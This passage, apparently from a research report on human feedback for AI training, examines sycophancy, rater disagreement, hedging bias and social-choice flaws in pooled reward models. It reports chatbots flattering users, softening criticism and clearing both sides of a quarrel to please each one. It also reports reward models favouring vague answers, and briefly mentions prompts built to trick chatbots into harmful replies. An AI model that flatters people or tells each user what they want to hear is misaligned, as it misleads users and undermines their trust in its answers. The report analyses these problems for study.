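### Whether people trust flattery

The users in OpenAI's trial liked the sycophantic model, but this doesn't show that they trusted its answers. Some evidence suggests that flattery also persuades. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattering the participant was the advisers' tactic most closely associated with success. This is only a correlation, and an adviser may find it easier to compliment someone who is already starting to agree.

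*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people deciding about a donation preferred advice from an AI to advice from another person. The AI was also more sycophantic, according to both the participants and an analysis of the chats. Yet people made similar decisions whether they had advice from the AI, a person or no one. A company that saw only their ratings would have overestimated how effective the AI's advice was. Neither study varied flattery while keeping the rest of the advice the same, so they can't show how much trust the flattery itself produced.

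Sycophancy persisted after that version of GPT-4o, and researchers' tests may understate how much of it the public encounters. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer models on stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using both the consumer apps and the APIs that developers and most researchers use. The models were generally more sycophantic in the apps, for example in softening criticism of people the forum had judged to be at fault.

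There were exceptions. In one test, researchers gave the models each side's account of the same quarrel in turn and counted how often a model cleared both people of blame. DeepSeek did this 43 percent of the time in its app and 82 percent through its API. If somebody is to blame, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but each user sees only the favourable one and has no reason to trust it less.

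### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Feedback buttons reach far more people than paid rating does, and those people have real questions and something at stake, but they choose whether to press the buttons. Suppose 40 of 100 users like a flattering answer and 10 percent of them press thumbs-up, while the other 60 dislike it and 2 percent of them press thumbs-down. The company would receive an average of 4 thumbs-up for every 1.2 thumbs-down, a 77 percent approval rate for an answer that most users disliked. OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how many users press the buttons or how they differ from those who don't, so outsiders can't tell whether the actual bias favors flattering answers.

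A thumbs-up or thumbs-down, like a rater's choice between two answers, doesn't include a reason. Written replies are more informative. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections that users had typed during real conversations, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without seeing these comments. The larger model addressed the problem 89 percent of the time with the user's comment and 70 percent without it. The smaller model did so 53 percent of the time with the comment and 26 percent without it.

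An AI judge often missed these gains. When only the version written with the user's comment had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that version 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. A developer who used such a judge in place of users would often reward answers that still contained the mistake.

Even a clear comment may not apply to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the comments and found that only about 48 percent would be relevant to every user who asked the same question. In their example of a comment that would not be, a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A thumbs-down from that person would have marked the recipe as bad.

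## What rating datasets show about disagreement

To tell whether a low rating reflects the answer or the rater, a developer needs to know who gave the rating and, ideally, what other people thought of the same answer. Some public datasets now include this information, and they show a good deal of disagreement about AI answers. The usual way of collecting ratings hides much of this disagreement. But a person's country, age or religion is a weak predictor of which answer they will prefer.

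### Linking ratings to people in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. In late 2023, each worker filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI, then had about six conversations with chatbots. Some conversations were about any topic the worker liked, some about a subject important to them, and some about an issue that people around them disagree on.

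In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was stored as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so participants applied their own norms. An anonymous ID links each rating to the rater's survey.

Participants mostly agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, giving each an average importance of between 86 and 90 on a 100-point scale. They were split on whether an AI should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a wide spread.

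The models' rankings depended on where people came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

The regional differences are weak evidence about culture. Participants wrote their own prompts, so people in different regions rarely judged the same answers. Random samples of 100 participants also produced noticeably different model rankings, so a model's rank in a small regional group could shift several places by chance.

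In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of getting the top rating when it appeared alongside three others. This was a clear lead over the 25 percent expected if all four were equally good, but participants still preferred another model more often than not. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. They may be right, but the 45 percent figure also reflects cases where one person liked different models for different questions.

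Kirk and colleagues also simulated a developer who lets a small panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels at random from the US sample, found each panel's favourite model, and checked how highly the wider population had rated it. Panels of 10 chose poorly more often than panels of 100, and all-male panels tended to choose models that other people liked less. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people chose models that did better on average across the whole population but worse among people who were not white.

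### Why similar answers hide disagreement

Suppose two people each tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One wants an answer that draws on their faith, and the other wants a secular one. If the chatbot offers them four secular answers, both may pick the most warmly written one, and the dataset will record them as agreeing.

This example comes from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta. A formula shows why more ratings would not help. Let t be how religious an answer is, and v how much a particular rater likes that. The rater's choice between answers A and B depends on

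r(A) − r(B) = difference in everything else + v × (t(A) − t(B))

If both answers are equally secular, the last term is zero for any value of v, so no number of such comparisons would show which raters want a religious answer.

To find out how much people disagree about which AI answers they prefer, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help talking to their mother, and chose among four answers in their own language. One was a language model's ordinary answer. The researchers had selected the other three to express different values, two at opposite ends of a scale and one in between.

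Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, meaning individual autonomy. Scores on the first scale range from 0 for someone who always chose the traditional answer to 1 for someone who always chose the secular one.

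In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The countries hardly differed, which is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's scales are best known for describing differences between countries. People's views on religion or authority may have less influence on what they want from a chatbot helping them write a headline.

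Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more secular or more self-expressive than the middle one. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time. In English, all 21 models gave almost entirely secular, self-expressive answers. They leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

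The paper reports that the models' English answers matched only 41 percent of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score that any model received on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure is therefore a share of people, and it does not mean that people disliked 59 percent of the answers. Someone who scored below either minimum could still be content with most of what the models write. The scores also leave out every time a participant chose the model's ordinary answer over the other three, and those may be the times when the models' usual values suited them best.

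### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually generate the answers to be compared by running a model several times on the same prompt. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, did not reliably produce a wider range of values, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. When the models produced four answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 percent of the time.

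Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking one model to write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did not mention tradition or survival in the instruction, but coverage rose to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values.

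Some arithmetic shows how hard it would be to get the same result by brute force. If each independent answer has probability p of being traditional, the chance that at least one of n answers is traditional is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a set of four answers has a 15 percent chance of including a traditional one, each answer has about a 4 percent chance of being traditional. Raising the chance for the set to 60 percent would take about 23 answers, far too many for a rater to compare. It would take even more if some prompts almost never produced a traditional answer.

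Using answers from many different models did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o act as a rater who always favoured one value, for example by choosing the more traditional answer. They then trained models on its choices. When GPT-4o chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, training barely shifted the trained models towards the favoured value. When it chose among four deliberately different answers from one model, the trained models beat their original versions on that value about 70 to 90 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change.

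The team used this method to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people who did not take part in the survey but came from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1 percent in PRISM. Raters also explained their choice in writing for 44 percent of the comparisons. They worked for a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, so the full dataset is not a representative sample of any country.

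The answers in Community Alignment, which a model wrote to represent diverse values, may also differ more from one another than the answers people normally see. The dataset can show what people disagree about, but it probably overstates how often they would disagree in ordinary use.

### Disagreement about harm

People sometimes disagree about which requests an AI should treat as dangerous. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 (such as asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (such as asking how to traffic children across borders). The researchers chose these from more than 62,000 requests that a language model had written at graded levels of harm, using a method that favoured borderline ones. Raters disagreed, for example, about a request for the objects that academic papers most often mention in cases of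 self-harm.

Because of this selection, the level of disagreement is not typical of everyday requests. But since everyone rated everything, Li and colleagues could compare the effects of the request and the rater. Features of the request, such as whether it involved a crime or harm to a child, explained 27 percent of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent, or 6.9 percent counting combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to see more harm, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to see less.

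### When several answers are acceptable

Two raters who choose different answers may not disagree, because each might have accepted the other's choice. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Malaysia. One example is the question of when the country became independent. The usual answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, but 1963 is also defensible, because that is when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

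Twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two raters accepted more than one answer. In one case, all three raters accepted practical advice about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winning answer per prompt would discard answers that most raters approved of.

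Raters accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted that share at random, two or more answers would have won a majority for about 80 percent of the prompts, close to the observed 79 percent. The observed figure therefore reflects how readily people accepted answers, and isn't evidence that particular answers appealed to particular cultural groups. The raters' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different answers, but 20 people cannot show how common each view is in Malaysia.

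The study points out that if a rater must pick one answer, the data will always record the other as worse, even when the rater would have been happy with both. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people with no real opinion, for example about two greetings, will still give a rating because the task requires one. It recommends letting raters say they are unsure.

These datasets also differ in how many people judged the same prompt and how much each person judged:

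| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PluriHarms | Malaysian study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 100 | 20 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | 100 | 3 |
| Typical amount per person | 6 conversations | 26 conversations | 150 requests | About 16 prompts |

Each prompt in PRISM has only one rater, so it is hard to tell whether an unusual rating reflects the rater or the question. PluriHarms makes it possible to tell, but only for American raters and 150 requests.

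### Raters' bias against uncertainty

Raters can also share a preference that harms users, and comparing groups of raters would not expose it. The best-documented example is the dislike of hedging that Zhou and colleagues reported in *Relying on the Unreliable*. It would be natural to assume that the raters liked confidence, but the counts do not support this:

| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
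|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contains a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Expressions of confidence and hedges were both slightly more common in the texts that raters rejected. Raters chose plain texts, which had neither, a little more often than confident ones, and chose hedged texts least often. This preference for plain texts still encourages overreliance, because people in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on confident ones.

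The differences are small, and raters may have had good reasons for some of them. A model is more likely to hedge on questions it is likely to get wrong, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because of their mistakes. The counts don't show whether raters rejected a text for its hedging or for its mistakes.

Newer evidence comes mainly from reward models. Fein and colleagues added hedges to otherwise identical answers and found that reward models penalized them, so mistakes in the hedged answers can't explain the penalty. They reduced the penalty by identifying the pattern of internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones and removing it. After that, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. The models evidently contained some information about when a hedge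 was appropriate, but the general penalty had overridden it.

However, reward models do not always reproduce raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgments and found that the models favoured vague answers and jargon more than people did. This doesn't contradict the penalty on hedges, because vagueness is different from hedging ("many factors affect blood pressure" is vague but not unsure). The mismatch does mean that a penalty in a reward model is only indirect evidence of what raters prefer. The bias against hedging clearly persists in newer reward models, but it is less certain that raters still have it.

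People may still dislike some kinds of caution. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered an answer's score, though refusals lowered it more. Training on these ratings would therefore tend to remove the kind of reminder that one of the psychiatrists who rated mental health replies wanted.

Developers can also overcorrect such a bias. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, and developers have since curated training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models now penalise length so heavily that they sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

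Zhou and colleagues studied only English, so their results cannot show whether raters penalise hedges less in languages where hedging is routine. Researchers could use Community Alignment to test this in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but not in Japanese.

### How much group membership predicts

Some researchers find that a rater's demographic group affects ratings, and others find that it has little effect. Much of the conflict between these findings comes from measuring different things.

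Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that demographic effects depend on how a rater's group relates to the content. For example, whether a rater reads "quite good" as praise depends on whether the speaker is British or American and whether the rater knows the idiom. They also cite research in which people with negative beliefs about a group were less likely to label speech against it as hateful. They think the judgments of the group that a post attacks should sometimes count for more. On two datasets of toxic language, they predicted each group's judgments better by accounting for both the rater's group and the group that the post was about.

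*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests when demographic information helps language models predict whether people will judge a text offensive. The researchers used three datasets in which several people had rated each text, and ran the models with and without the raters' demographic profiles. The profiles made almost no difference to predictions for individual raters, even when the models reasoned explicitly about the rater's background. Accuracy was 58.7 percent without profiles and 58.8 percent with them. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text and compared them with the raters' average judgment, the profiles cut the squared error by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

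Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each judgment into three parts:

judgment = typical view of the text + shift for the rater's group + individual remainder

A demographic profile can help with the first two parts but not with the remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² for one person, its variance in the average of n people is σ²/n. With 100 raters, the variance falls to a hundredth, while the shift for the group stays the same. The demographic information is no more accurate, but the noise is now too small to obscure it.

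In these datasets, no single trait such as age, gender or ethnicity explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people judged the same text. Even a small percentage can reflect a large gap between groups. Suppose two equally large groups judge a post, and half of all the raters call it offensive. If the shares who call it offensive differ by d between the groups, group membership explains d² of the variation. A gap of 10 percentage points therefore corresponds to 1 percent, and a gap of about 25 points to 6.2 percent.

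Averaging over many texts can also hide strong effects on a few of them. If two groups differed by 40 points on one post in ten and agreed on the rest, group membership would explain 16 percent of the variation on the divisive posts but only about 1.6 percent overall. Gupta and colleagues' argument is about such divisive posts, so the low figures in Wang and colleagues' study do not refute it.

### From a group average to one person

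Even a 25-point gap between two groups is a poor basis for guessing what one person thinks. If 62.5 percent of one group and 37.5 percent of the other find a post offensive, a model that assigns everyone their group's majority view will be wrong about 37.5 percent of people. Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Suppose 20 in 100 users are religious, and 60 percent of them would prefer words of comfort that mention faith, compared with 30 percent of the others. That makes 12 religious users and 24 non-religious ones. Religious users are twice as likely to want this answer, but most of the people who want it aren't religious. A chatbot that guessed a user's religion from their name and answered accordingly would disappoint many people in both groups.

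Group averages are still useful for decisions about groups, but much less so for choosing how to answer a particular user. They can show, for example, that an all-male panel is choosing models that other people like less, or that a dataset contains none of the answers that many religious people would want.

In PluriHarms, a person's own past ratings were a better guide to their other ratings than the average ratings of all participants. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests, its predictions for the other 50 were off by an average of 19.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 points when they gave it the average ratings instead. Some of that improvement may come from learning how strict each person is, which wouldn't help predict which of two answers a person would choose.

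The gain was far smaller in PRISM. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tried to predict which answers participants would prefer. Information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved it by 1.11. Participants differed consistently in what they rewarded, especially in how much they liked long answers, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to measure these preferences well. PRISM's answers also lacked variety, which may have hidden other differences.

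Chen and colleagues also found that participants' specific complaints predicted how much length affected their ratings, while their general priorities, such as how much they valued creativity or accuracy, did not. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less credit for length than others did.

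## What a single reward learns from people who disagree

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to all raters' choices, without regard to who made them. Each answer gets a single score even when raters want opposite things, and the highest-scoring answer may not be the one people prefer most strongly on average.

### Seventy raters against thirty

The following example is invented. A hundred raters compare two answers to the same medical question, one confident and one hedged. Seventy of them choose the confident answer 80 percent of the time. The other thirty choose the hedged answer 99 percent of the time. If every rater judges the pair equally often, the share of comparisons that the confident answer wins is

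0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.563

Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns a choice rate p into a reward difference (ln is the natural logarithm):

r(confident) − r(hedged) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| | Choose the confident answer | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (70 raters) | 80% | 1.39 |
| Minority (30 raters) | 1% | −4.60 |
| Everyone's choices pooled | 56.3% | 0.25 |
| Average of the two groups' reward differences | | −0.41 |

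The pooled reward favours the confident answer by 0.25, so training would make the chatbot more confident. But if the developer fitted a reward to each group and averaged the two, the average would be 0.7 × 1.39 + 0.3 × (−4.60), or −0.41, which favours the hedged answer.

The two methods disagree because a choice rate can't fall below zero, however strong the preference behind it. Suppose the minority had chosen the hedged answer only 90 percent of the time. Their reward difference would have been −2.20, and the average would have favoured the confident answer by 0.31. Raising that rate from 90 to 99 percent more than doubles the minority's reward difference and reverses the average, but it lowers the pooled choice rate for the confident answer by less than three points, from 59 to 56.3 percent. Even if the minority chose the hedged answer every time, the pooled rate would be 56 percent.

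*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes the general problem. If each person makes one comparison, the data reveal only the average choice rate, however many people take part. To recover the average strength of preference, a developer needs the same person to make the same comparison several times. Halving the gap between two models' average scores adds only a fixed number to the repeats required, but public data rarely include any repeats. One release from the comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The proof also treats repeated choices as independent, whereas a real person would probably remember their first choice.

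### Comparing strengths between people

The average of −0.41 makes sense only if strengths of preference are comparable between people. The minority choose very consistently in the data, but reading this as a strong preference assumes that a 99 percent choice rate reflects the same strength of feeling in everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In their model, a person's choice depends on how much more they value one answer than the other, multiplied by a number β that measures how consistently people choose what they value more and is the same for everyone.

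If the thirty raters had a higher β, perhaps because they read more carefully, their actual preference would be weaker than −4.60. The average would reach zero if they were about 1.4 times as consistent as the majority, and beyond that it would favour the confident answer. The pooled reward has the same problem, because it gives a rater with a mild preference as much influence as a rater with a great deal at stake if both choose their preferred answers equally often.

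*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) distinguishes how consistently people prefer an answer from how much the improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text with an obvious spelling mistake corrected, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry formula assigns both improvements about the same reward. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices, although the test favoured the first model because it had trained on the same kind of data it had to predict.

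Measuring preferences in money does not make them comparable between people either. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. Whether that holds for the seventy and the thirty is the point in dispute. *PEBS* (2026) points out that scores out of 100 have a similar weakness, because raters use the scale differently.

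### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not given to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity or instructions, or even the day of the week. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most customers but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

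Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which people choose it over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In that case, the best-fitting rewards predict exactly as many wins for each answer as it actually had:

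sum over other answers B of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sum over B of P(A over B)

The left side rises with r(A), so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. With only two answers, the winner is the one people choose more than half the time, as in the invented example. With three, the result can be stranger. This case comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs and assumes that people always choose the answer they value more:

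| Answer | Value to each person | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average value and would beat B or C in a direct vote, 60 percent to 40. The pooled reward still puts B first, because 90 percent of people prefer B to C. If the developer removed C, A would come first. If the developer added a second copy of C, B's win rate would rise to 73 percent and A's would stay at 60.

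Such copies are common because language models often express one answer in many slightly different ways, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The number of paraphrases of a weak answer can therefore affect which of two better answers ranks first. Halpern and colleagues also explain that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics of the method consider the favoured answers bland, though its defenders see them as a compromise.

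Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling still ranks answers by their average value if people's deviations from that average follow the same pattern for every answer. Careless clicks and passing moods may come close to this, in which case enough data will cancel them out. Pooling can distort the ranking when some answers divide people more than others do. Hedged answers may be among the more divisive ones if some raters consider hedges polite and others find them evasive.

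No algorithm could solve the problem in general without repeated comparisons. Suppose half the people in one town value a hedge at +3 and the other half at −1, while in another town the values are +1 and −3. If people always choose what they prefer, both towns split evenly between hedged and plain answers. The average person gains from hedging in the first town and loses in the second, but the towns' comparisons look the same. Longer rankings would supply some of the missing information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that a developer needs rankings of three or more answers to identify hidden types of rater.

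Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden instructions, using a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful reply higher 52 percent of the time, the one trained on the harmlessness ratings 4 percent, and the one trained on both 25 percent. This is good evidence that pooling ratings can weaken a norm that one set of raters applied firmly. It is not specific evidence for the Borda count, since many ways of combining the ratings would give a figure between the other two.

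A voting rule can also give voters reasons to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent who prefer A in the table above said they preferred C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 65 to 35 percent, and A would come first. Most paid raters have little reason to do this, but a company that trains on feedback from the public could face organised groups that do.

### What social-choice theory proves about RLHF

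Social-choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers test a rule by checking whether it meets certain reasonable-seeming conditions, called axioms. Pooled rewards fail several of these axioms, though some failures matter more in practice than others.

One axiom says that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each of the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has the highest Borda score, which is the number of individual comparisons an option wins. Red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2. Choosing red breaks the axiom, but whether that is a failure depends on what the group wants from the rule,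 since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last.

Developers often change the rule without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many reduce several raters' judgments of a pair to a single majority label. This records a 56-to-44 split as a plain win for one answer. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts blue first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to ordinary RLHF, finding that it does respect majorities if only one person judges each pair. But such a dataset contains no record of disagreement about any pair, even if people disagree a great deal.

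Sometimes no answer is preferred by a majority to each of the others. Suppose three raters rank a plain, a hedged and a confident answer from best to worst. The first ranks them plain, hedged, confident; the second hedged, confident, plain; and the third confident, plain, hedged. Two raters prefer plain to hedged, two prefer hedged to confident, and two prefer confident to plain. No set of rewards can represent this cycle, because the reward for the plain answer would have to be higher than itself. The pooled reward gives all three answers the same score, as if nobody had a preference. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that majority preferences must contain a cycle like this whenever no answer beats all the others.

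A weaker axiom, unanimity, requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. The pooled reward satisfies unanimity if it can give any answer any score, but real reward models calculate scores from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model that adds up weighted features can violate unanimity. For example, suppose a model weighs only length and caution, and most of its training pairs differ greatly in length. Training will mainly make the weight for length accurate, so the model may misjudge a pair that differs slightly in both features, even if every rater preferred the more cautious answer.

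In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that more flexible reward models, including neural networks with one hidden layer, can fail in the same way. In an idealised setting, simple weighted rewards do respect unanimity if the training pairs differ evenly in every direction, so a better choice of pairs might help. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that a large group of raters will seldom all agree. They think unanimity matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness, and treats each principle as a voter.

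How much do users lose overall? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by what they call distortion:

distortion = best possible average value / average value that the trained model achieves

A distortion of 2 means users get half the value they could have had. If each person makes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least roughly β/2 for some population, where β again measures how consistently people choose what they value more. When β is 5, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the better one 99 percent of the time, yet even the best training method could give some populations only about 40 percent of the achievable value. Nash learning, which looks for answers that no alternative beats on average, matches this limit. RLHF can do at least twice as badly when β is large, and worse still when training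 must keep the chatbot close to its starting model.

These figures are worst cases. In an experiment by Brodkey and colleagues using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their own method, which avoids pooling by giving different groups different answers.

### Differences of value, of language and of accuracy

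Social-choice theory takes preferences as given and asks how to combine them. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) notes that its axioms are for cases without an obvious "ground truth". A preference for hedged medical answers may or may not be such a case. The thirty raters in the invented example could have chosen the hedged answer for at least three reasons:

- **Values:** they want to hear about any doubt, even if the answer is less reassuring as a result.
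- **Language:** in their language or profession, a hedge is ordinary courtesy and a flat statement sounds arrogant. They take both answers to be equally sure.
- **A mistake about accuracy:** they wrongly believe that the drug in question is dangerous, so they choose the answer that is less firm about its safety.

The reward model would fit the same −4.60 in every case. Ten thousand more raters would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show why people chose as they did. The majority's choices are just as ambiguous, since some of the seventy may have mistaken a confident tone for competence.

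The developer should respond differently to each reason for disagreement. Training on a mistake makes the model worse for everyone, including the people who made it. If the difference is in language, the chatbot can change its wording, as long as readers still understand how likely the answer is to be right. The developer has to decide whose preference to follow only when people differ in what they value, because no fact about the drug can settle that disagreement.

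Two further tests could help separate the reasons. In one, raters answer questions about drugs for which the developer already knows the right answer. The other is a reliance test like the game with Marvin.

| Reason for choosing the hedged answer | Questions with known answers | Reliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Values | They recognise right answers as well as other raters do | A hedge makes them much more careful |
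| Language | They recognise right answers as well as other raters do | A hedge makes little difference |
| Mistake about accuracy | They reject right answers about the drug | They decline to act on right answers about the drug, hedged or not |

Questions with known answers are more decisive than a reliance test, which can show that people understand a hedge as a warning but not whether they like it mainly because it is polite. To check this, the developer could add an answer that expresses no doubt but is courteous in other ways. Raters who choose it as often as the hedged answer probably want courtesy.

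These tests work best if the people who supply the ratings also take them. Zhou et al. and Rathi et al. tested reliance, but not in the raters whose choices trained the models. Many questions, such as how to console a friend, also have no known answer to test against.

### Two approaches to disagreement

*Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s research agenda on the weaknesses of human supervision, assumes that AI outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see it immediately, and that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. It treats raters' biases and reasoning flaws as sources of systematic error, and aims to design a process that rewards good outputs despite them. Computer code is a natural example, since a program either runs or doesn't, even though a rater may not be able to tell which by reading it.

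AISI suggests studying whether it helps to combine several raters' judgments, let raters discuss an answer first, or give more weight to those who are more confident. Weighting by confidence could let social norms affect the result again. If two raters are equally accurate but one says "I'm certain" and the other says "perhaps" out of politeness, the first will count for more. AISI also raises the option of giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, which would be fairer because it depends on their record rather than on how they speak.

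Pluralistic alignment starts from the opposite assumption, that some disagreement reflects differing values that a model should take into account. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective, such as that of a religion or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

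In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use the example of whether a city should create more car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would present the cases for expanding them, expanding them with exemptions, and making no change. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility would do so. If half the population supported expansion, a distributionally pluralistic model would support it in half of its answers.

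AISI differs in emphasis. Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" alongside biased judgment as an obstacle to good supervision. But a developer still has to decide which approach to apply to each disagreement, and the two can give very different results.

### A Japanese hedge and a question of family duty

The first case is a chatbot that gives a hedged answer to a geography question in Japanese. People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. The question has one correct answer, and the reader will be right or wrong to rely on the chatbot. This case fits AISI's assumption well. The developer can aim for wording that leads readers to rely on answers about as much as the accuracy of those answers justifies.

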